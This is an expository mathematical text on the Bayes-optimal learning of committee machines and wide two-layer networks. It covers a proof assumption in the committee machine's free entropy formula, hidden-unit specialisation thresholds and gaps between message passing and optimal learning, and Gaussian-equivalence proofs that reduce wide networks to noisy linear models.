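Write $G_d(t,R_1,R_2)$ for the mean overlap $\mathbb E\langle Q\rangle_t$. The path for the upper bound solves

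$$R_1'=2\alpha\nabla\Psi(G_d),\qquad R_2'=G_d .$$

Let $D(t)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the solution with respect to its starting values. Differentiating the equations gives $D'=AD$ with $D(0)=I$, where $A$ contains the derivatives of the right-hand sides with respect to $R_1$ and $R_2$. Since $(\ln\det D)'=\mathrm{Tr}(D^{-1}D')=\mathrm{Tr}A$, the determinant is the exponential of an integrated divergence:

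$$J(t)=\exp\int_0^t\Big\{\mathrm{Tr}\,\frac{\partial\,[2\alpha\nabla\Psi(G_d)]}{\partial R_1}+\mathrm{Tr}\,\frac{\partial G_d}{\partial R_2}\Big\}\,dv .$$

This is Liouville's formula. Each trace adds up the response of every independent entry to a change in the matching entry of the strength.

**The response to $R_1$ is provably nonnegative.** $R_1$ is the strength of a linear Gaussian observation. Changing it by a small symmetric matrix $A$ changes the mean overlap, to first order, by

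$$\frac1d\sum_{i,j}\mathbb E\big[C_{ij}\,A\,C_{ij}^{\mathsf T}\big],$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the posterior covariance between $w_i$ and $w_j$. As a linear map on symmetric matrices, this response is symmetric and positive semidefinite. The second derivative of $\Psi$ has the same properties, because $\Psi$ is convex. By the chain rule, the first trace is the trace of a product of two such maps, which is never negative.

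**The response to $R_2$ is the unproved part.** Assumption 1 states that

$$\mathrm{Tr}\,\frac{\partial G_d}{\partial R_2}=\sum_{l\le l'}\frac{\partial\,\mathbb E\langle Q_{ll'}\rangle}{\partial(R_2)_{ll'}}\ge0$$

everywhere the derivative exists. (The original paper labels the two components of the differential equation in one order in its lemma and assumption and in the opposite order in the equations. The version here follows the equations, as the determinant requires.)

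The lower bound also needs the assumption. Its path keeps $r$ constant, which removes the first trace from the exponent but not the second.

For $p=1$ the second trace is a single derivative, which is nonnegative because a larger $R_2$ gives the student more information. The same argument works for matrices, but it gives a weaker conclusion. If $R_2$ increases by a positive semidefinite matrix, then so does the mean overlap. This does not fix the sign of the trace. Consider the map

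$$\begin{pmatrix}a&c\\c&b\end{pmatrix}\;\mapsto\;\begin{pmatrix}b&-c\\-c&a\end{pmatrix},$$

which leaves the eigenvalues unchanged and so takes positive semidefinite matrices to positive semidefinite ones. The entries $a$ and $b$ do not respond to themselves, and $c$ responds to itself with a factor $-1$, so the trace is $-1$. Nothing suggests that a network behaves like this, but the information argument cannot rule it out.

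The assumption holds in simple cases, such as when the output is a linear combination $v^{\mathsf T}W^*X_\mu/\sqrt d$ plus Gaussian noise. Then $R_2$ only changes the variance of the effective noise. The response to $A$ is $(v^{\mathsf T}Av)K$ for some positive semidefinite matrix $K$, and the trace of this linear map is $v^{\mathsf T}Kv\ge0$.

Once $J\ge1$ is established, the rest of the proof follows the one-layer argument. Both $\psi$ and $\Psi$ are convex functions of a matrix, so Jensen's inequality and the choice $r=2\alpha\nabla\Psi(q)$ give the matching bounds.

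### Has anyone removed the assumption?

For a related problem, Barbier and Reeves found a way to avoid the determinant in *Information-theoretic limits of a multiview low-rank symmetric spiked matrix model* (2020). Their hidden signal is an $N\times p$ matrix with $p$ fixed, and the student sees noisy products of this matrix with its transpose. They say that, among such low-rank problems, the adaptive method had previously worked only for the one in *Mutual information for low-rank even-order symmetric tensor estimation* (2019), which has special symmetries.

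In the usual method, the strength of the small extra observation is both the starting value of the differential equation and the variable over which the proof averages to make the overlap concentrate. Barbier and Reeves use a separate observation for each role. The one for averaging has a matrix strength $\lambda$ with entries of order $s$. They use the mean overlap of the model with $\lambda=0$ to define the path, so the path does not depend on $\lambda$, and averaging over $\lambda$ requires no change of variables.

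The price is a mismatch, since the path follows the overlap $\bar Q_0$ of the model without the observation, while the true mean overlap is $\bar Q_\lambda$. More data cannot lower the overlap, so $\bar Q_\lambda-\bar Q_0\succeq0$, and it suffices to control the trace of the difference. This is the purpose of the other observation, which has strength $\eta I$. Let $I_\lambda(\eta)$ be the mutual information per component. A larger $\eta$ leads to a larger strength along the whole path, and this gives

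$$\mathrm{Tr}(\bar Q_\lambda-\bar Q_0)\le2\,\frac{d}{d\eta}\big(I_0(\eta)-I_\lambda(\eta)\big).$$

Averaging over $\eta$ between 0 and $\delta$ leaves only the values at $\eta=0$ and $\eta=\delta$, divided by $\delta$. Each difference $I_0-I_\lambda$ is of order $s$, so the averaged mismatch is $O(s/\delta)$, which vanishes if $s$ tends to zero faster than $\delta$. Barbier and Reeves refer to Reeves (2020), *Information-Theoretic Limits for the Matrix Tensor Product*, for the full proof that the strengths grow with $\eta$.

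This idea seems to carry over to the committee machine, because it relies on the order between matrices rather than on traces, and the committee machine's mean overlap increases in that order with both $R_1$ and $R_2$. But no published proof seems to do this. A 2021 thesis with the same theorem, *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning*, keeps the assumption. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, cite both 2020 papers for the limiting optimal error and still state it "under a technical assumption", although their remark discusses only the small amount of side information that breaks symmetries. Chen and Xia (2021), in *Free energy of multi-layer generalized linear models*, replace the path with a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, but their model has a single unknown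 vector that passes through known random weights, so its order parameters are numbers rather than matrices.

### Two hidden units

The formula predicts what physicists call the specialisation transition, which cannot occur in a one-layer network. In the committee machine with $p=2$, the label is $+1$ or $-1$ if the two hidden units agree and 0 if they disagree, so exchanging the units does not change any label. With little data, the optimal student learns what the units have in common but cannot tell them apart, and its estimates of the two weight vectors are identical. With enough data, each estimate aligns with a different one of the teacher's units. Physicists knew of this transition long before the proof.

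The diagonal entries of the overlap matrix, $q_{00}$, are the overlap between an estimate and its own teacher unit, and the off-diagonal entries, $q_{01}$, are the overlap between an estimate and the other unit. The eigenvalues $q_{00}+q_{01}$ and $q_{00}-q_{01}$ measure how well the student estimates $w_1^*+w_2^*$ and $w_1^*-w_2^*$, respectively. The second eigenvalue is zero before specialisation.

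Exchanging the units reverses the sign of $w_1^*-w_2^*$ but does not change the labels, so the labels are even in this direction, as in phase retrieval. This is why the student needs a minimum amount of data before it can learn anything about the difference. As with other symmetries, the prediction for the overlap holds only if the student also gets a small amount of side information, in this case to tell the units apart.

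Aubin and colleagues solved the stationarity equations $q=2\nabla\psi(r)$ and $r=2\alpha\nabla\Psi(q)$ numerically. They also extended approximate message passing to several hidden units. The algorithm's state evolution iterates the same two equations. Simulations with $d=10^4$, averaged over ten instances, agreed closely with state evolution.

| Network | What happens | Value of α |
|---|---|---|
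| p = 2, Gaussian weights | Hidden units specialise, continuously | 2.04 |
| p = 2, weights ±1 | Optimal student jumps to perfect prediction | 1.54 |
| p = 2, weights ±1 | Message passing specialises | 1.58 |
| p = 2, weights ±1 | Message passing reaches perfect prediction | 1.99 |
| Large p, Gaussian weights | A specialised solution appears | 7.17 p |
| Large p, Gaussian weights | The specialised solution becomes optimal | 7.65 p |

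For Gaussian weights and $p=2$, the transition is continuous, and message passing finds the optimal solution on both sides of it.

With weights $\pm1$, the optimal student goes directly from an unspecialised solution to perfect prediction at $\alpha\approx1.54$. A counting argument shows that perfect prediction is impossible below $\alpha=4/3$. The label is 0 half of the time and $+1$ or $-1$ a quarter of the time each, so it carries at most $\frac32\ln2$ nats, while identifying the teacher takes $2\ln2$ nats per input dimension. Message passing specialises at 1.58, but its error only drops to zero at 1.99. Between 1.54 and 1.99, the data determine the teacher but message passing does not find it.

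The transition requires a nonlinear activation. If the hidden units are linear, the output depends only on the sum of their pre-activations, so the data contain no information that distinguishes one unit from another.

### Many hidden units and the plateau

For larger $p$ the integrals become too expensive, but the formula simplifies again when $p\to\infty$ after $d\to\infty$. Holm Schwarze calculated the optimal error in this limit in 1993, assuming that $q$ treats all hidden units alike:

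$$q=q_d\,I+\frac{q_a}{p}\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. The student has specialised if $q_d>0$. Restricting the search to such matrices is an unproved assumption, known as committee symmetry.

Take Gaussian weights with $\rho=I$. Minimising over $r$ leaves $\frac12\big(\mathrm{Tr}\,q+\ln\det(I-q)\big)+\alpha\Psi(q)$, and for the matrix above the first part equals

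$$\frac12\Big[p\,q_d+q_a+(p-1)\ln(1-q_d)+\ln(1-q_d-q_a)\Big].$$

Let $\tilde\alpha=\alpha/p$ be the number of samples per weight. The potential is then of order $p$, and $q_a$ appears at this order only through $\Psi$, which increases with it. The best choice is therefore the largest allowed value, $q_a=1-q_d$. In other words, the student has learned the sum of the teacher's weight vectors almost perfectly, because it now has far more than $d$ samples. What remains is a function of $q_d$ alone,

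$$\frac12\big[q_d+\ln(1-q_d)\big]+\tilde\alpha\,\Psi .$$

For the committee machine, the sum of many hidden signs is nearly Gaussian, so $\Psi$ has the same form as for a perceptron, with the overlap replaced by

$$\kappa=\frac2\pi\,\big(1-q_d+\arcsin q_d\big).$$

Aubin and colleagues report the test error $\frac1\pi\arccos\kappa$. Without specialisation, $\kappa=2/\pi$ and the error stays at its plateau of 0.28, however large $\tilde\alpha$ is. Their measure is half the minimum squared error on the label, which equals the probability that a random posterior draw mislabels a new input. A student who always gives the more likely label has a lower error rate, $\frac1\pi\arccos\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.21$. A perceptron whose weight vector is the sum of the teacher's vectors has the same error rate as this student.

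A specialised solution first appears at $\tilde\alpha\approx7.17$. At 7.65 its potential overtakes that of the unspecialised solution, and the optimal student switches abruptly to the specialised one. Evaluating the potential at this transition gives $q_d$ of about 0.94, so the reported error falls from 0.28 to about 0.20. With more data, the error decreases like $1.25/\tilde\alpha$.

Message passing does not make this switch. Near $q_d=0$, the first part of the potential is about $-q_d^2/4$, while $\kappa$ grows only by $q_d^3/(3\pi)$. The loss outweighs the gain for small $q_d$, so the unspecialised solution remains a local maximum for every $\tilde\alpha$. An algorithm that starts with no knowledge of the individual units stays there. Aubin and colleagues concluded from a more detailed expansion that message passing cannot reach the optimal error while $\alpha$ grows more slowly than $p^2$.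 With 100 hidden units, the optimal student needs about $765\,d$ samples to leave the plateau, whereas message passing needs at least on the order of $10{,}000\,d$, up to an unknown constant factor.

### The gap depends on the activation

The committee machine's gap comes from a missing quadratic term, so we may ask which activations have one. Defilippis and colleagues study networks with a real-valued output

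$$Y=\frac1{\sqrt p}\sum_{k=1}^p\sigma(z_k),$$

possibly with noise, where $z_1,\dots,z_p$ are the pre-activations and $\sigma$ has mean zero under a standard Gaussian. Let $c_k=\mathbb E[\sigma(z)\mathrm{He}_k(z)]$, where $\mathrm{He}_k$ is the $k$-th Hermite polynomial, for example $\mathrm{He}_2(z)=z^2-1$. Under committee symmetry and without noise, their large-$p$ expansion gives $\Psi=\text{const}-\frac12\ln h(q_d)$ at $q_a=1-q_d$, with

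$$h(q_d)=\sum_{k\ge2}\frac{c_k^2}{k!}\,\big(1-q_d^k\big).$$

This is the variance of the output that the student cannot predict. The linear term is absent because the sum of the weight vectors is already known.

Both thresholds follow from this function. Near $q_d=0$, the labels add $\tilde\alpha c_2^2q_d^2/(4h(0))$ to the potential, which also has a term $-q_d^2/4$. If $c_2\ne0$, the unspecialised solution becomes unstable at $\tilde\alpha=h(0)/c_2^2$, and message passing specialises. For ReLU with its mean subtracted, $h(0)=\frac14-\frac1{2\pi}$ and $c_2^2=\frac1{2\pi}$, so this happens at $\tilde\alpha=\frac\pi2-1\approx0.57$. If $c_2=0$, it does not happen at any finite $\tilde\alpha$.

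If the activation's derivative has a finite mean square, as ReLU's does, $h$ vanishes in proportion to $1-q_d$ as $q_d\to1$. The potential then behaves like $\frac{1-\tilde\alpha}2\ln(1-q_d)$, which diverges to $+\infty$ for $\tilde\alpha>1$. This suggests that one noise-free sample per weight is enough for the optimal student to recover the teacher, whether or not $c_2$ is zero.

When $c_2=0$, the size of the gap depends on what Defilippis and colleagues call the noise sensitivity exponent. It is the smallest integer $\beta$ for which

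$$\mathbb E\big[\sigma(z)^\beta(z^2-1)\big]\ne0 .$$

For even activations they prove that message passing needs $\alpha$ of order $p^\beta$. From the point of view of a single hidden unit, the other $p-1$ units act like Gaussian noise, by the central limit theorem. The unit's own contribution to the label has relative strength $\lambda=1/p$, so the problem resembles a one-layer network with label $\sqrt\lambda\,\sigma(z)+\xi$, where $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise. The stability condition for one-layer networks then puts the message-passing threshold at

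$$\frac1\alpha=\mathbb E_y\Big[\big(\mathbb E[z^2-1\mid y]\big)^2\Big].$$

Expanding the right-hand side in powers of $\lambda$ gives terms that contain $\mathbb E[\sigma^k(z^2-1)]$ for $k=1,2,\dots$, and the first one that does not vanish is

$$\frac{\lambda^\beta}{\beta!}\Big(\mathbb E\big[\sigma(z)^\beta(z^2-1)\big]\Big)^2 .$$

Hence $\alpha$ is of order $\lambda^{-\beta}=p^\beta$. Most activations with $c_2=0$ have exponent 2, including $\mathrm{He}_4$ and the higher Hermite polynomials of even degree. Larger exponents exist but require careful tuning.

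For activations that are not even, Defilippis and colleagues have a calculation but no theorem. If $c_2=0$, the calculation rules out specialisation by message passing whenever $\alpha$ grows more slowly than $p^{3/2}$, and they ask whether the true order is again $p^\beta$. The sign function is a delicate case because its even powers equal 1 and its odd powers equal the function itself, so its exponent $\beta$ is infinite. A threshold of order $p^\beta$ would then exclude specialisation whenever $\alpha$ grows as any power of $p$, which is far stronger than the limit of order $p^2$ from Aubin and colleagues.

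These gaps concern the dependence on $p$. For fixed $p$, efficient methods often achieve the right order in $d$. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) shows that a two-layer network, trained one layer at a time by gradient descent, learns generic functions of a few linear combinations of the input with about $d$ samples and $d^2$ computing steps, up to logarithmic factors. The first layer needs more than a constant number of gradient steps to find the teacher's features efficiently. *Optimal Spectral Transitions in High-Dimensional Multi-Index Models* (Defilippis, Dandi and colleagues, 2025) derives spectral methods by linearising message passing and shows that they start to detect the relevant directions at the optimal threshold.

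### Narrow networks since 2025

The fixed-$p$ theory also applies to some architectures that look quite different. In *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks*, Troiani, Cui and colleagues (2025) consider several attention layers, the building blocks of transformers, acting on a short sequence of $d$-dimensional tokens. When the weight matrices have a fixed small rank, the output depends on the tokens only through a fixed number of projections, regardless of the number of layers. Flattening the sequence into one long vector turns the model into a network of the kind treated in this section, with a block-diagonal weight matrix. Troiani and colleagues take their statistical limits from the free entropy theorem of Aubin and colleagues. In a two-layer example, the student learns the layers one after the other, at different values of $\alpha$.

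*Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues, 2025) uses the replica method to study networks with many hidden units, but far fewer of them than input dimensions. The theory allows general activations and loss functions, with known second-layer weights. Specialisation again occurs when the number of samples is proportional to the number of weights. According to the theory, the transition for ReLU can change from continuous to discontinuous.

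They compared the predictions with Langevin dynamics, a noisy form of gradient descent that samples from the posterior if it runs long enough. In the hard phase, sampling takes exponentially long, so they also started runs near the teacher's weights to reach the specialised solution. Ordinary gradient descent does not sample from the posterior, but it found solutions with the same test error as Langevin dynamics.

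None of these formulas for large $p$ has a rigorous proof. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues take $d$ to infinity before $p$, and they describe the extension to widths that grow as a power of $d$ with exponent below one as heuristic. In the Bayes-optimal setting, if the activation has $c_2=0$, their predicted test error agrees with the physics prediction for networks of width proportional to $d$. For other activations, the two predictions agree at every $\tilde\alpha$ only when $p/d$ tends to zero.

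## When does a wide two-layer network have the same free entropy as a linear model?

A wide two-layer network has the same limiting free entropy as a noisy linear model when the number of samples grows only in proportion to the input dimension and the number of hidden units. With this little data, the nonlinear part of the hidden layer acts like independent noise added to each label. The proof interpolates between the network and a generalised linear model. The limiting free entropy of that model is already known, so the interpolation does not have to end at a decoupled model.

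The student now has to learn the second layer as well. The teacher has inner weights $W^*$, a $p\times d$ matrix, and readout weights $a^*$, a vector with $p$ entries. All of these are independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the labels follow

$$Y_\mu\sim P_{\rm out}(\cdot\mid S_\mu),\qquad S_\mu=\frac{1}{\sqrt p}\;a^*\cdot\varphi(h_\mu),\qquad h_\mu=\frac{W^*X_\mu}{\sqrt d},$$

where the activation $\varphi$ acts on each of the $p$ pre-activations separately. In this section the free entropy is $\bar f_n=\frac1n\mathbb E\ln Z$, per sample rather than per input dimension. The letter $\rho$ also changes its meaning, since the mean square of every weight is 1.

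### A straight line plus noise

Let $Z$ be a standard Gaussian number. The multiple of $z$ that best approximates $\varphi(z)$ in mean square is $\rho z$, and by Gaussian integration by parts

$$\rho=\mathbb E[Z\varphi(Z)]=\mathbb E\,\varphi'(Z),\qquad \varepsilon=\mathbb E\,\varphi(Z)^2-\rho^2 .$$

The remainder $\varphi(z)-\rho z$ is uncorrelated with $z$ and has mean square $\varepsilon$. Gaussian equivalence replaces this remainder by independent noise:

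$$\frac{1}{\sqrt p}\;a^*\cdot\varphi(h_\mu)\quad\longrightarrow\quad\rho\,\frac{v^*\cdot X_\mu}{\sqrt d}+\sqrt\varepsilon\;\xi^*_\mu .$$

The vector $v^*$ stands in for $W^{*\mathsf T}a^*/\sqrt p$, whose $d$ entries are nearly independent standard Gaussian numbers when $p$ is large. (Theorem 1 in the 2023 paper of Camilli and colleagues prints $\varepsilon^2$ for the difference $\mathbb E\varphi^2-\rho^2$, but the rest of the paper uses $\varepsilon$.)

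The coefficients are easy to compute for the activation $\varphi(x)=\mathrm{erf}(x/\sqrt2)$, which equals $2N(x)-1$, where $N$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian $Z$. Since $N(Z)$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, $\varphi(Z)$ is uniform on $[-1,1]$, and $\mathbb E\varphi^2=\frac13$. The derivative is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,e^{-x^2/2}$, and averaging it gives $\rho=1/\sqrt\pi\approx0.564$. Hence $\varepsilon=\frac13-\frac1\pi\approx0.015$, so the noise accounts for only 4.5% of the variance of $\varphi(Z)$.

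The replacement needs justification because the inputs and weights fully determine the remainder, so a student who had learned $W^*$ and $a^*$ could predict it exactly. The claim is that the data are too scarce for the student to learn anything useful about it. Earlier proofs of Gaussian equivalence covered networks whose hidden weights are random and stay fixed during training. Here the student's weights depend on the data, so those proofs do not apply directly.

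### A path with fixed coefficients

Camilli and colleagues join the two models through

$$S_{t\mu}=\sqrt{1-t}\;\frac{a^*\cdot\varphi(h_\mu)}{\sqrt p}+\sqrt t\;\rho\,\frac{v^*\cdot X_\mu}{\sqrt d}+\sqrt{t\varepsilon}\;\xi^*_\mu ,$$

with labels $Y_\mu\sim P_{\rm out}(\cdot\mid S_{t\mu})$. The student knows the inputs and $t$ and has to infer $a^*$, $W^*$, $v^*$ and all the $\xi^*_\mu$. At $t=0$ this is the network, and at $t=1$ it is the linear model. The variance of $S_{t\mu}$ is close to $(1-t)\,\mathbb E\varphi^2+t(\rho^2+\varepsilon)=\mathbb E\varphi^2$ at every $t$.

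As in the one-layer proof, let $u=\ln P_{\rm out}$, and let $s_{t\mu}$ be $S_{t\mu}$ with a posterior draw in place of the true values. Write $u'_\mu$ and $u''_\mu$ for the derivatives of $u$ at $S_{t\mu}$, and a dot for the derivative in $t$. Differentiating both the law of the data and $\ln Z_t$ gives

$$\bar f_n'(t)=\frac1n\,\mathbb E\Big[\ln Z_t\sum_\mu u'_\mu\,\dot S_{t\mu}\Big]+\frac1n\,\mathbb E\Big\langle\sum_\mu u'(s_{t\mu})\,\dot s_{t\mu}\Big\rangle .$$

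The Nishimori identity makes the term with the posterior average vanish, as it did for one layer.

In the remaining term, every part of $\dot S_{t\mu}$ contains a Gaussian variable that belongs to the teacher. Camilli and colleagues split the network's part into its linear approximation and the rest, then integrate by parts over a different variable in each piece. The result is

$$\bar f_n'(t)=\frac1{2n}\,\mathbb E\Big[\ln Z_t\sum_{\mu,\nu}U_{\mu\nu}\,C_{\mu\nu}\Big],\qquad U_{\mu\nu}=u'_\mu u'_\nu+\delta_{\mu\nu}\,u''_\mu ,$$

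where $\delta_{\mu\nu}$ is 1 if $\mu=\nu$ and 0 otherwise, and $C_{\mu\nu}$ is the sum of four contributions:

| Part of $S_{t\mu}$ | Variable | Contribution to $C_{\mu\nu}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Network, linear part | $W^*$ | $-\rho\;\frac{X_\mu\cdot X_\nu}{d}\;\frac1p\sum_i a_i^{*2}\,\varphi'(h_{\nu i})$ |
| Linear model | $v^*$ | $+\rho^2\;\frac{X_\mu\cdot X_\nu}{d}$ |
| Network, nonlinear part | $a^*$ | $-\frac1p\,\big(\varphi(h_\mu)-\rho h_\mu\big)\cdot\varphi(h_\nu)$ |
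| Added noise | $\xi^*_\mu$ | $+\varepsilon\,\delta_{\mu\nu}$ |

The weights produce a double sum over samples because the same weights enter every label. The noise $\xi^*_\mu$ enters only one label, so it contributes only to the terms with $\mu=\nu$.

No overlap appears in this derivative. In the one-layer proof, integrating over the inputs produced overlaps because $\ln Z_t$ depends on the inputs. Here, the teacher's weights and noise affect $\ln Z_t$ only through the labels, which stay fixed during the integration by parts, so the derivatives with respect to those weights and noise never act on $\ln Z_t$. The path needs no adaptive function because there is no unknown overlap to follow, and $\rho$ and $\varepsilon$, which depend only on the activation, already make the contributions cancel. The proof also avoids the difficulty with learned weights, since the student's weights occur only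 inside $\ln Z_t$ and the teacher's weights in the table are independent of the inputs. The theorem about the linear model at $t=1$ still needs the adaptive path.

### Which contributions cancel

The contributions from $W^*$ and $v^*$ combine to

$$\rho\;\frac{X_\mu\cdot X_\nu}{d}\,\Big(\rho-\frac1p\sum_i a_i^{*2}\,\varphi'(h_{\nu i})\Big),$$

and the bracket tends to zero by the law of large numbers. For different samples, the factor in front is also small, of order $1/\sqrt d$, because independent inputs in high dimension are nearly orthogonal.

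The contributions from $a^*$ and $\xi^*$ depend on whether the sample indices $\mu$ and $\nu$ are equal. When $\mu=\nu$, the nonlinear part contributes about $-(\mathbb E\varphi^2-\rho^2)=-\varepsilon$, which the added noise cancels. When $\mu\ne\nu$, the added noise contributes nothing, so the nonlinear part must be small on its own. There are about $n^2$ such pairs, compared with $n$ diagonal terms, so the error per term must be much smaller.

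For the erf activation, we can see how small these terms are. If two pre-activations have correlation $c$, then

$$\mathbb E\big[\varphi(h_{\mu i})\,\varphi(h_{\nu i})\big]=\frac2\pi\arcsin\frac c2=\frac c\pi+\frac{c^3}{24\pi}+\dots$$

The term $c/\pi=\rho^2c$ is the linear part, so the nonlinear part has a mean of about $c^3/(24\pi)$. At $d=1000$, a typical $c$ is 0.03, and this mean is about $4\times10^{-7}$. But the nonlinear part is an average over $p$ hidden units, and it fluctuates around its mean by about $\sqrt{\varepsilon/(3p)}$. With 500 hidden units, the fluctuations are about 0.003, several thousand times the mean.

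### Why the free entropy must concentrate

Even small contributions could add up over $n^2$ pairs, so the proof also uses the random signs of $U_{\mu\nu}$. Given the teacher's weights, the noise $\xi^*$ and the inputs, every $U_{\mu\nu}$ has mean zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument that controlled the norm of the weights in the one-layer proof therefore works here too, and it gives

$$|\bar f_n'(t)|\le\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac1n\ln Z_t\Big)^{1/2}\Big(K\sum_{\mu,\nu}\mathbb E\,C_{\mu\nu}^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

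for some constant $K$. Squaring the double sum produces terms with four sample indices, but almost all of them average to zero, which leaves a sum over pairs.

Camilli and colleagues prove that the variance of $\frac1n\ln Z_t$ is at most a constant times $\frac1n+\frac1d$. They hold the readout weights fixed and apply the inequality above in the same way. The inner weights are the hardest part because there are $pd$ of them. After averaging over the inputs and label noise, a direct estimate of the rate at which the free entropy changes with each inner weight is of order $1/\sqrt{pd}$. The squares of these rates add up to a constant, which is too large to show that the variance vanishes. Integrating by parts once more, over an input entry, shrinks each estimate by a factor of $\sqrt d$ and reduces the sum to order $1/d$.

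Multiplying the variance by the sum of the $\mathbb E\,C_{\mu\nu}^2$ gives the following bounds on the square of the derivative. Each has a further factor $1+n/d$.

| Terms | Bound on the squared derivative |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear part and added noise, μ = ν | $1/p+1/\sqrt d$ |
| Nonlinear part, μ ≠ ν | $n/p+n/d^{3/2}$ |
| Linear part of the network and linear model | $n/(dp)+n/d^{3/2}$ |

Since the bounds hold for every $t$, integrating over the path proves the 2023 theorem. Writing $\bar f_n^{\,\rm lin}$ for the free entropy of the linear model,

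$$\big|\bar f_n-\bar f_n^{\,\rm lin}\big|=O\left(\sqrt{\Big(1+\frac nd\Big)\Big(\frac np+\frac n{d^{3/2}}+\frac1{\sqrt d}\Big)}\right).$$

The theorem requires an odd activation whose first three derivatives are continuous and bounded. The readout function, which turns $S_\mu$ into a label before Gaussian noise is added, must be bounded, along with its first two derivatives.

The term $n/p$ restricts the result to networks with many more hidden units than samples. It comes from fluctuations of order $1/\sqrt p$ in the off-diagonal terms. Each of the $n^2$ pairs contributes a squared fluctuation of order $1/p$, and the variance of the free entropy removes only a factor $n$, leaving $n/p$. With 2,000 samples, a ratio $n/p$ of 0.01 requires 200,000 hidden units. The bound does not cover the proportional regime, where $n/p$ stays fixed, and Camilli and colleagues could not tell in 2023 whether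 the equivalence held there. The bound is also uninformative for fixed $p$, as it should be, because a committee machine with several units is not a linear model.

If $n$ grows faster than $d$, the factor $1+n/d$ matters too. The bound then vanishes only if $n$ is much smaller than both $d^{5/4}$ and $\sqrt{dp}$. (A remark in the paper allows $n$ to approach $d^{3/2}$, which overlooks this factor.)

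### From free entropy to test error

Equal free entropies also lead to equal test errors, but the proof takes another step. The student receives some additional labels, each multiplied by $\sqrt\lambda$ and with Gaussian noise added. By the identity of Guo, Shamai and Verdú, the derivative of the mutual information in $\lambda$ is proportional to the squared error in predicting these labels. The interpolation argument still works with the additional data, so the mutual informations of the two models have the same limit for each $\lambda$. They are concave in $\lambda$, so their derivatives also converge wherever the limit is differentiable. Letting $\lambda$ and the fraction of additional labels go to zero then gives the original test error.

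### Any number of layers, with proportional widths

In 2025, Camilli and colleagues removed the condition that $n$ be much smaller than $p$ and extended the theorem to any fixed number of hidden layers. Let $d_{\min}$ be the smallest layer width, counting the input as a layer. The difference between the mutual information per sample of the deep network and that of the linear model is

$$O\left(\Big(1+\sqrt{\frac n{d_{\min}}}+\frac n{d_{\min}}\Big)\frac1{\sqrt{d_{\min}}}\right).$$

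When $n$ and all the widths are proportional to $d$, this is $O(1/\sqrt d)$. The 2023 bound is never better than $d^{-1/4}$, however wide the hidden layer is.

The improvement comes from integrating over the inner weights in the off-diagonal terms as well. The weights $W^*$ sit inside the activation, so this isn't directly possible. The proof therefore introduces an independent copy $\widetilde W$ of $W^*$ and a second interpolation, along a quarter circle:

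$$h_\mu(\tau)=h_\mu\sin\tau+\frac{\widetilde W X_\mu}{\sqrt d}\cos\tau,\qquad0\le\tau\le\frac\pi2 .$$

At $\tau=0$ the nonlinear part depends only on the copy and averages to zero, because $\varphi$ is odd. The nonlinear part at $\tau=\frac\pi2$ is therefore, on average, an integral over $\tau$ of

$$\dot h_{\mu i}(\tau)\,\big(\varphi'(h_{\mu i}(\tau))-\rho\big).$$

The dot now denotes the derivative with respect to $\tau$. Given the inputs, $\dot h_\mu(\tau)$ is Gaussian and independent of $h_\mu(\tau)$, just as the velocity of a point on a circle is perpendicular to its position. Since $\dot h_\mu(\tau)$ appears outside the activation, we can integrate by parts over it.

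Each resulting term contains an additional small factor. One group of terms has the inner product of two inputs multiplied by an average of $\varphi'-\rho$, which is also small. Another group involves a third sample $\eta$ and has coefficients

$$\frac{X_\mu\cdot X_\eta}{d}\;\frac{1}{p^{3/2}}\sum_i a_i^*\,\varphi'(h_{\eta i})\,\big(\varphi'(h_{\mu i}(\tau))-\rho\big)\,\varphi(h_{\nu i}).$$

Because the $a_i^*$ have random signs, the sum is of order $\sqrt p$. The coefficient is then of order $1/p$ when $\eta=\mu$, instead of the earlier $1/\sqrt p$, and even smaller when the two samples differ. In the proportional regime, the off-diagonal pairs now contribute $O(1/d)$ to the squared derivative.

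For deeper networks, Camilli and colleagues remove one hidden layer at a time, starting with the last, by replacing it with a linear map and noise. The replacement requires the outputs of every hidden layer to resemble fresh Gaussian inputs in two respects. Their squared norms, divided by the width, must concentrate, and the outputs for different samples must stay nearly orthogonal. Both properties pass from one layer to the next, and near-orthogonality does so because $\varphi$ is odd.

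The paper gives $n=o(d_{\min}^{3/2})$, slightly beyond the proportional regime, as the range of validity, because its published bound vanishes there. But the appendix bounds the off-diagonal terms by $(1+n/d_{\min})\sqrt n/d_{\min}$, which vanishes only for $n=o(d_{\min}^{4/3})$. For $d_{\min}=1000$, these limits correspond to about 32,000 and 10,000 samples. The written proof therefore supports the smaller range, and the result for proportional $n$ is unaffected. The concentration proof assumes that all widths are proportional to one another.

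The activation now needs only two continuous derivatives, both bounded. The readout function must be odd and satisfy the same conditions, which allows the identity function and so ordinary regression. (Some estimates in the appendix still use a bounded readout, as in 2023.)

### An explicit limit for the network

The formula for the linear model now gives the limit for the network. For a two-layer network in the proportional regime, with $\alpha=n/d$,

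$$\frac1d\,\mathbb E\ln Z\;\to\;\sup_{0\le q\le1}\;\inf_{r\ge0}\Big[\tfrac12\big(r-\ln(1+r)\big)+\alpha\Psi(q)-\frac{rq}2\Big],$$

$$\Psi(q)=\mathbb E\ln\int\frac{du\,e^{-u^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\;P_{\rm out}\Big(\tilde Y\,\Big|\,\rho\sqrt q\,V+\sqrt{\rho^2(1-q)+\varepsilon}\;u\Big).$$

Here $V$ and $\tilde Y$ have the same meaning as in the one-layer formula. The nonlinear part adds $\varepsilon$ to the variance that the student cannot explain. The width $p$ does not appear in the limit.

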